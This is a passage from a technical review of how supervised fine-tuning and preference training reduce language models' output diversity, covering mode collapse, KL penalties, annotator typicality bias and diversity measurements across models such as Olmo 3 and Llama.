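The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is strongest on style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on increasing numbers of mathematics examples and sorted its mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. Accuracy on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions followed a power law in the number of training examples, with no sign of an early plateau.

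They also trained one copy of the model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time. The favourable comparisons in the early work may therefore have measured style more than ability. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to preferences like GPT-4o's would also have favoured the model that was wrong more often.

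*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate superficial knowledge from the rest of what alignment adds. It counts knowledge as superficial if a pretrained model can acquire it by changing only the final step that converts internal features into token scores. Changing that step was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also could not reduce the KL divergence from the tuned model to zero.

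Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that superficial knowledge need not be confined to that final step. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that adapts the model. Retraining the final step gave programs that were neither short nor very accurate, and much shorter programs did better. Three pretrained models initially scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent, and a 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4 percent.

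This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can need very little information to become good at a task and far more to reach its best performance, so testing the hypothesis requires specifying a level of performance. But the measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A 545-byte program may take many examples and a lot of computation to discover, just as a policy only a few nats from the reference model may take millions of samples to find.

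Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, fit the hypothesis less well than ordinary assistants. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32B reasoning model with 1.5B models that had no reasoning training. Disagreement between the models' first choices initially fell to about 20 percent of positions, then rose again to about 30 percent. The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, in words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The difference in size complicates the comparison, but a 1.5B model with reasoning training agreed closely with the 32B model from the start, so size is unlikely to be the main cause.

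Seemingly stylistic words like "Wait" can start a check that changes the final answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that pretrained models already have such reasoning behaviours and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one. The paper tested this by using a reasoning model's activity to decide when to trigger these behaviours inside the corresponding pretrained model. For QwQ-32B, which had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning, this closed only about 20 percent of the performance gap between the two models. So timing alone, at least as this method captures it, leaves most of QwQ-32B's improvement unexplained.

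How many tokens shift, and which ones, also depends on the type of training. Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed far more positions than reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. *The Imitation Game* (2026), using Lin and colleagues' rank test, also found more shifts with SFT than with GRPO. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reinforcement learning mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words irrelevant to the problem. All three comparisons used reasoning tasks. If the pattern also holds for ordinary assistants, much of the token-level difference between a pretrained model and its RLHF-trained version may come from the SFT stage.

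## Why preference training concentrates probability on a few answers

Tuned models often give much the same answer every time, even when many others would be acceptable. Preference training can cause this in four ways. Its objective can have a narrow optimum, annotators can favour text because it is typical, training can turn a slim majority preference among annotators into near certainty in the model's outputs, and the training process can narrow the model further than the objective requires.

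### Small reward gaps and a weak penalty

The formula for π* multiplies the original odds of one answer against another by exp(reward gap/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show how narrow the optimum can be. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, it becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means people prefer the higher-reward answer only 52.5 percent of the time.

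The formula also gives the value of β at which a better but rarer answer overtakes a more likely one. In one simulation, the reference model gave about 1.7 percent probability to an answer with a reward of 0.75 and 0.26 percent to an answer with a reward of 1. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.13. The trained policies favored the first answer at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10, so in this case the policy concentrated on one answer because training had worked.

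If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at every value of β. Equal rewards are common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets one point. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 9.9 percent of the time, by an unusual method 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. When β is small, the optimal policy uses the standard method 99 percent of the time and the unusual one 1 percent. The unusual method is ten times as common as before, but still 99 times rarer than the standard one.

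When correct answers have equal rewards, the objective neither adds nor removes variety among them. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. That standard is stricter than preserving the reference model's variety.

### Why the direction of the KL penalty matters less than it seems

The direction of the KL divergence, a common explanation for mode collapse, matters in the textbook example because the fitted distribution is a bell curve, which cannot have two peaks. The target in that example has two. Minimising KL(curve ‖ target), the "reverse" direction, puts the curve on one peak, while minimising KL(target ‖ curve), the "forward" direction, stretches it over both. When GX-Chen and colleagues used a more flexible distribution, both directions recovered both peaks.

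The penalty in RLHF also measures the distance from the reference model, not from the target. Reversing it therefore changes the target. If the penalty is KL(π₀ ‖ π), the optimum is

π(y|x) = β π₀(y|x) / [Λ − r(x, y)]

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The table applies both penalties to the four answers from the earlier example.

| Answer (reward) | Reference | Usual penalty, β = 1 | Reversed penalty, β = 1 | Usual penalty, β = 0.2 | Reversed penalty, β = 0.2 |
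|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 60% | 26.3% | 19.9% | 0.002% | 4.0% |
| B (1) | 30% | 35.7% | 14.9% | 0.13% | 3.0% |
| C (2) | 9% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| D (3) | 1% | 8.8% | 56.4% | 94.2% | 91.2% |

At β = 0.2, D gets more than 90 percent of the probability under both penalties. The reversed penalty leaves more probability on the other answers, but divides it mostly according to how likely they were before training, so the worst answer ends up more likely than the second best. Under either penalty, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other.

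In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still see the reverse direction as the root cause. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and calculates each answer's target share from its reward. It then penalises the squared difference between these shares and the model's own. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9 percent for solution quality, against 40.1 for GRPO. With problems presented as images, the scores were 43.1 and 38.4.

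These gains don't settle the question, because DMPO also changes the target. It gives equal probability to equally good answers in a group, however rare they were under the reference model. The direction of the divergence probably matters more when a network cannot represent its target or when training stops early.

### Changing the reward to keep several good answers

If the objective causes collapse, changing the reward should restore diversity without any change to the training algorithm. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers that score above some threshold, MARA picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

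r(x, z) + β log [π₀(z|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Suppose only C and D are correct, and each earns one point. C is the anchor, and at β = 0.1 the reward for D rises from 1 to 1.22. This offsets C being nine times as likely as D, so the optimum gives them equal probabilities instead of 90 and 10 percent. At β = 0.001, an increase of 0.002 would be enough.

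In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned one point for either. GX-Chen and colleagues tried several strengths of the ordinary KL penalty, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward.

The results for open-ended chat are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and evaluated it with another. For each prompt, they also estimated how many of ten answers were meaningfully different and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

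| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a related algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so most of those differences could be noise. Neither version of MARA brought semantic diversity back to its starting level. One likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of strings, so two wordings of the same idea count as two good answers. A model can therefore satisfy the new objective without producing a wider range of ideas.

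MARA also produced small gains in drug design. On one task, it found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the existing method, and the two sets were about equally varied. The evidence that the objective causes collapse is strong for the number task but limited for open-ended writing.

### Annotators prefer typical text

In ordinary RLHF, equally good answers may not receive equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues model this typicality bias as

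r(x, y) = true quality + α log π₀(y|x)

Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When α is positive, the power is above one, so here preference training sharpens the distribution over whole answers. Suppose four equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Without the bias, training would leave these probabilities unchanged. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the probabilities become 79, 19, 2.5 and 0.1 percent.

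To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two pretrained models. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer was rated more helpful from the difference between the two answers' averages. The coefficient on this difference was their estimate of α.

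The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers' averages differed by one standard deviation, the more typical answer's odds of winning were 42 to 47 percent higher than in a pair with equal averages. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five pretrained models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This comparison did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 annotated one of the datasets.

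Among equally correct answers, a clear, well-organised one may be both more predictable and more helpful, so α probably includes some legitimate preferences as well as bias.

Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 straight into the formula gives a power of 6.7, which overstates the effect. The regression used average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the average is the whole-answer log-probability divided by 200, so the power is only 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. Even that small increase above 1 can matter, because whole-answer probabilities differ enormously. If two answers' averages differ by one standard deviation, the bias multiplies the odds of the more typical one by 1.42 at β = 1 and by about 33 at β = 0.1.

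In most RLHF, the reference model is the SFT model, but this bias favours text to which pretrained models assign high probability. At the optimum, the bias multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the pretrained model's. The trained model therefore favours the pretrained model's most typical phrasing, which may not be what the SFT model would have written most often.

### How a 60/40 majority becomes nearly unanimous

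Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can also produce a policy that ignores the preferences of a large minority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy that maximizes reward gives only the majority's answer, even when preferences are split 51 to 49 percent.

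With a penalty, the result depends on β and the reference model. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b. As in the earlier DPO example, the optimal policy's odds of a over b are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces a when it produces either a or b.

| Reference model gives a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
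|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% |

If the reference model has no preference between two answers, the policy matches the annotators' split at β = 1. With the same reference model and β = 0.1, DPO's default, the policy gives the answer that 40 percent of annotators prefer less than 2 percent of the time. If the reference model strongly favors the minority's answer, the majority's choice can remain very rare at β = 1.

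Xiao and colleagues found that the reference models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, given randomly generated pairs of answers, often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer answer is usually much less likely even if it expresses the same opinion. The probabilities of particular strings are therefore a poor measure of how often a model takes each side.

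The proposed fix replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If annotators split 60/40 between two answers, the model then gives those answers probabilities in the same ratio. But without a reference model, nothing reliably keeps the trained model from producing nonsense. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about its own tokens, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

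A second version applied the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. The divergence between the policy's two-way preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

Collecting more preference data would not remove the problem, because the training objective causes it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) contrast preference training with SFT. If the example answers split 60/40 between two opinions, SFT trains the model toward that same split. They fine-tuned four models on answers to three public opinion surveys. Answers from three of the models initially repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents' answers, and with enough examples all four models came close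 to the human rate.

Whether a model should match the split among annotators depends on the question. If 60 percent of annotators pick the correct date for a battle, the model should give that date every time. On a matter of taste, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60 percent of users, while drawing answers at random in a 60/40 ratio satisfies only 52 percent. Matching is more useful when people use models to generate ideas, simulate survey respondents or learn what others think. A Bradley–Terry reward model records only the 60/40 split, so it cannot distinguish a real difference in taste from annotators' mistakes.

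### When training overshoots its optimum

Training can also make a policy narrower than its objective requires. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. It follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no KL penalty. For any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

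Here A, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more likely one gets a larger update because the advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time, correct answer B 20 percent and a wrong answer 50 percent. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, A has about 82 percent and B about 17 percent. The odds of A to B have risen from 1.5 to nearly 5, whereas reward tilting would have left them unchanged. *RL's Razor* predicts that training without a penalty preserves the odds between correct answers, but this example shows that the prediction depends on how the algorithm updates the policy.

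With equal rewards, these odds grow more slowly than the exponential rate described by Sinha and colleagues, who also call collapse inevitable. A correct answer's advantage equals the share of wrong answers, so updates shrink as the policy improves. In this example, the odds reach about 13 when wrong answers fall to 0.1 percent, which takes roughly ten times as many updates. GRPO reduces this slowdown because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, which raises a correct answer's advantage from 0.01 to about 0.1 when 1 percent of answers are wrong.

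In one test on a grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, with the same reward for both. GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end it reached the first almost every time. If every path had been equally likely, the second outcome would have appeared one time in six. The test included an entropy bonus, but it was not enough to prevent the collapse.

Their remedy divides each sample's reward by the fraction of samples in the group that reach the same outcome. If seven of eight samples reach one outcome and one reaches another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 for each of the seven and 8 for the other. They compared this method with GRPO, both with a KL penalty, on three tasks in which a language model has to produce as many different valid hypotheses as possible. GRPO recovered 16, 32 and 9.5 percent of the valid hypotheses, and the new method recovered 44, 90 and 61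 percent.

The new method also changes the optimum, so these gains don't prove that GRPO had gone past its own optimum. The method also has to recognise when two outcomes are the same, which is easy for a graph or a molecule but hard for a story. One of the drug-design comparisons probably exaggerates the benefit. The new method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules within 5,000 evaluations and the baseline found one, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, their version of this baseline had found 100 after about 1,400 evaluations.

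The number task gives clearer evidence of overshooting. The two numbers earn the same reward, so at the optimum they should keep the odds they had in the starting model. That model favoured 1, yet some runs ended up giving only 2, which is not the optimum for any value of β.

A more damaging kind of collapse can occur late in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models improve and then fall abruptly. This happened with five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen–Shannon divergence penalty.

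Huang and colleagues explain this concentration as a loss of strategies. They group two solutions under the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and both respond similarly to training on other solutions. On MATH-500, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. They prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and answer length, training is likely to put nearly all the probability on one strategy. They argue that accuracy then falls because a varied set of problems requires several strategies. Their alternative, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with different methods during training and balances how quickly it learns them. It improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.

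They also prove that a fixed KL penalty fails when one strategy's reward is high enough relative to β. With four equally likely strategies and β = 0.001, a strategy whose reward is 0.006 higher than the others' would get more than 99 percent of the probability. But this proof treats a strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. The whole-answer formula gives a different result when rewards are right-or-wrong. If two equally likely methods succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time, then as β approaches zero the optimum gives them 55 and 45 percent of the probability, because it keeps only the successful attempts from each.

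The proof's assumptions are more realistic when a model cannot learn which attempts within a method will succeed. The model can then improve only by switching to the better method, and even a small advantage can make it stop using the other.

### When a KL penalty preserves diversity

Rafailov and colleagues use the KL penalty partly to preserve diversity. Under the formula for π*, a reward gap of 2.3β multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by ten. With a gap that large, people prefer the higher-reward answer 91 percent of the time if β = 1, but only 56 percent of the time if β = 0.1. The penalty should therefore preserve variety among answers whose rewards differ by much less than 2.3β.

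Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At that value, if one answer were preferred to another 50.06 percent of the time, the optimal policy would shift their relative probability tenfold in favor of the preferred answer. Their runs probably stopped far short of that optimum. In such cases, ending training early probably preserves more variety than the KL penalty does.

A penalty must also be strong enough to counter the feedback that favours common answers. In the example with A at 82 percent, B at 17 and wrong answers at 1, setting β = 0.001 makes the push towards A about 18 times as strong as the penalty's pull back towards the original odds. At β = 0.1, the pull is more than five times as strong as the push. Sinha and colleagues' theorem does not cover training with a penalty, so it does not show that collapse is inevitable with one.

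With exact gradients, even a weak pull toward the pretrained model should eventually restore the original odds of A and B if training continues, because the push fades as the wrong answers disappear. But real training uses samples, which seldom include B once it has become rare. When the penalty is part of the reward and the algorithm only compares answers within a group, the model learns nothing from a group of eight identical copies of A, because they all get the same score.

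The penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model already has. If the SFT stage has made that model repetitive, a strong penalty will tend to keep the trained model repetitive too.

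## How much output diversity is lost, and at which training stage

SFT can remove more output diversity than preference training does, though researchers often blame RLHF for the loss. The tuned model that made mode collapse widely known had not gone through RLHF.

### The model that made mode collapse famous

In 2022, alignment researchers compared davinci, a pretrained version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. When they asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there is no one answer, and it often gave its chosen tokens probabilities above 99 percent. When they asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 percent.

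Tuning did more to text-davinci-002 than lower its temperature, since raising the temperature again did not restore varied answers. At 1.4, the model still gave much the same reply about bugs, and at 1.9 its answers became nonsense before they became varied. The model also tended to return to its usual ending after the researchers rewrote part of an answer. In one test they inserted a strange sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, and the last sentence was still word for word the same.

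The researchers attributed all this to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had also started from a different pretrained model, code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong model to compare it with.

A reply a few months later tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On one of the original prompts, the strong preference for 97 was gone. Across four random-number prompts, the pretrained model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two tuned models. The reply argued that RLHF was not the distinctive cause of mode collapse, and that SFT was the more likely cause in text-davinci-002.

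Four prompts about numbers are not much evidence, and people who used the models for writing disagreed. They found text-davinci-003 more monotonous than text-davinci-002, especially in poetry, where it kept producing cheerful verse. They also pointed out that measuring the entropy of a single token can miss this sameness, since a model could be quite uncertain about each next word and still always reach the same ending. For example, OpenAI researchers had once trained a model too hard on positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

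### Ways of measuring diversity

Most diversity measures quantify how much a set of answers to the same prompt differ from one another. The simplest counts distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. A common version averages over values of n from one to five and divides by the number expected from random draws, so that short answers don't score higher just for being short.

Embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate network converts each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between two answers' vectors, averaged over all pairs of answers. A third measure uses a classifier trained to recognise entailment. Measured diversity rises when statements from two answers contradict each other and falls when one follows from the other.

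These measures can give different results for the same pair of sentences. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like a stream" share almost no words but express the same idea. "The shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at ten" contradict each other, even though they share nearly all their words and probably have similar embeddings.

The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers:

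Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. If every pair among sixteen answers has a similarity of 0.88, the score is 1.9.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes per-input diversity, measured among several answers to the same prompt, from across-input diversity, measured among single answers to many prompts. A model that gives a fixed answer to each question has no per-input diversity but may have plenty across inputs, while a model whose stories all end at a wedding party has little of either.

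### RLHF compared with SFT alone

Kirk and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of the stages of RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, then trained that model with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05. As a third condition, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They measured diversity using 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, sampled at temperature 1.

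RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the n-gram and embedding measures, but made no meaningful difference on the entailment measure. Across inputs, the RLHF model was only slightly less diverse than the SFT model. Best-of-16, which used the same reward model, was at least as diverse across inputs as the SFT model on the n-gram and embedding measures. The reward alone therefore does not explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts became more alike.

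RLHF reduced diversity but gave better answers. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's, on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Kirk and colleagues also tested existing LLaMA 7B models trained to follow instructions. The RLHF version's advantage was clearest on the least familiar prompts, which asked for several steps in sequence. Its performance fell much less on these prompts than the SFT version's.

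For the instruction-following models, however, initial tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the diversity measures, which were designed for outputs of about a sentence, work badly on long answers. RLHF also made the answers longer, which makes the comparison harder.

They then tried to recover diversity in summarisation with a stronger KL penalty. This made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also reduced per-input diversity. In theory, a large enough penalty brings the optimal policy back to the SFT model, which was more diverse. The trained policies were therefore probably some way from their optimum, and raising the penalty did not reliably preserve diversity at the strengths they tried.

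These comparisons start from the SFT model, so they cannot show how much diversity had already gone by then.

### Following diversity through Olmo 3

The developers of the Olmo 3 model family released the version from each stage of training, along with the data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these versions, all with 7 billion parameters, to find where diversity was lost. They tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, with some truncation of unlikely tokens.

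The models all start from the same pretrained model and follow three training paths. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, went through SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero uses only reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards.

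The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most diversity on both of the longer paths. The paths ended with similar amounts of diversity but differed in how much they lost at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. They argue that training on answers from two teachers left the Think model's outputs so uniform that DPO had little diversity left to remove.

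The Instruct row combines the effects of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the pretrained model. Diversity fell to 38 percent of its original level in the first round and rose to 62 percent in the second, so SFT can restore diversity as well as remove it. SFT on the Instruct data alone might have reduced diversity by less than the net 38 points.

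The models mainly lost variety of meaning. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in Instruct, and the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording held steady or increased on many tasks. On story prompts, the Think model's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would suggest that training had made the stories more varied, but its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

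Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were uniform because the models reasoned before answering. Making them answer without reasoning first lowered accuracy by 18 percent on the GSM8K school math problems and 32 percent on one of the coding tests, but restored almost no diversity. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the models learned, not from the format of their responses.

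### Why RL-Zero kept so much

RL-Zero's 93 percent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because these models also improved much less than Instruct and Think. A model that barely changes will keep most of its diversity. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems per attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. On story prompts, they kept nearly all of the pretrained model's variety, and a judge model rated their stories about equal to the pretrained model's. Think and Instruct beat the pretrained model in more than 97 percent of the story comparisons.

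The loss of diversity also depended on the type of reward. The version trained to satisfy formatting instructions kept 99 percent of its diversity on average, and the versions trained on code kept 88 percent. These rewards all differ from a reward model trained on people's preferences, which can score one acceptable answer above another.

Even when the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the effect of reinforcement learning on diversity depends on the model it starts from. On GSM8K, it removed a further 37 points of the original diversity from the Instruct model, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. On most tasks, it slightly increased the diversity of the Think model, which had much less left before this stage.

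### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a pretrained model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training that fixes the wrong ones makes the set more uniform without removing anything a user would want. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers.

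On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the fall in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on one coding test and less than 10 percent on another. Most of the loss on that last test came from producing fewer programs that didn't work, while most of the loss on instructions came from giving fewer kinds of acceptable response.

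Narrowing among correct answers also limits how much a user gains by asking the same question several times. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93 percent of the time, so it had little room to improve. But on algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49 percent, taking the most common answer raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse.

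Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted diversity only among outputs good enough to use. They gave Llama models and their tuned versions 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Every model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical results.

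By this standard, preference training increased diversity. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models had more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but wrote so many more valid programs that they produced more distinct ones overall. For example, an SFT model might write 10 working programs out of 32, of which 9 do different things, while a preference-trained model writes 25, of which 15 do different things. Models trained with reinforcement learning had a much clearer advantage over SFT than models trained with DPO.

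Their main formula may exaggerate the gain because it averages over pairs of programs and counts a pair as different if only one of the two works. If a model's working programs all do the same thing, the model would score zero when all its programs work but about one half when half of them do. Going from very few working programs to about half could therefore raise the score without adding any variety.

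They repeated the experiment with 100 story prompts, using a language model to judge the stories' quality and how much their ideas overlapped. The preference-trained models' stories were much more alike than the SFT models' stories, but after adjusting for quality, the preference-trained models again scored higher on diversity. This result depends on how the judge weighs variety against quality, and a reader who wants an unusual story may weigh them differently.

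### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with several tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, on tasks that call for varied outputs. Three of the tuned versions came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the pretrained models gave a fairly even spread, while every tuned model strongly favoured 7. The pretrained models also chose 7 most often, by a small margin, so tuning probably amplified an existing preference. Among the tuned models, the SFT models came closest to an even spread. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models most often gave sequences with no repeats, whereas a truly random sequence most often contains three.

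West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could see each model's probabilities and always played the best reply to the model's most likely move, so any predictability lowered the model's score. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Perfectly random play would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

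| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

In hide and seek, the opponent found the 8B model 33 percent of the time before tuning, 59 percent after SFT, 75 percent after DPO and 78 percent after reinforcement learning. SFT increased predictability the most in this game, whereas DPO did in rock paper scissors. The pretrained models may have succeeded partly because they understood the instructions poorly, which could also make their choices hard to predict.

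West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the pretrained 70B model and two of its tuned versions. A poem by the pretrained model won for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none, and for overall preference on only one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the labellers who supply RLHF data have similar tastes, a reward model trained on their choices will do little to favour original poems. But the experiment was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

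### Similar answers from different models

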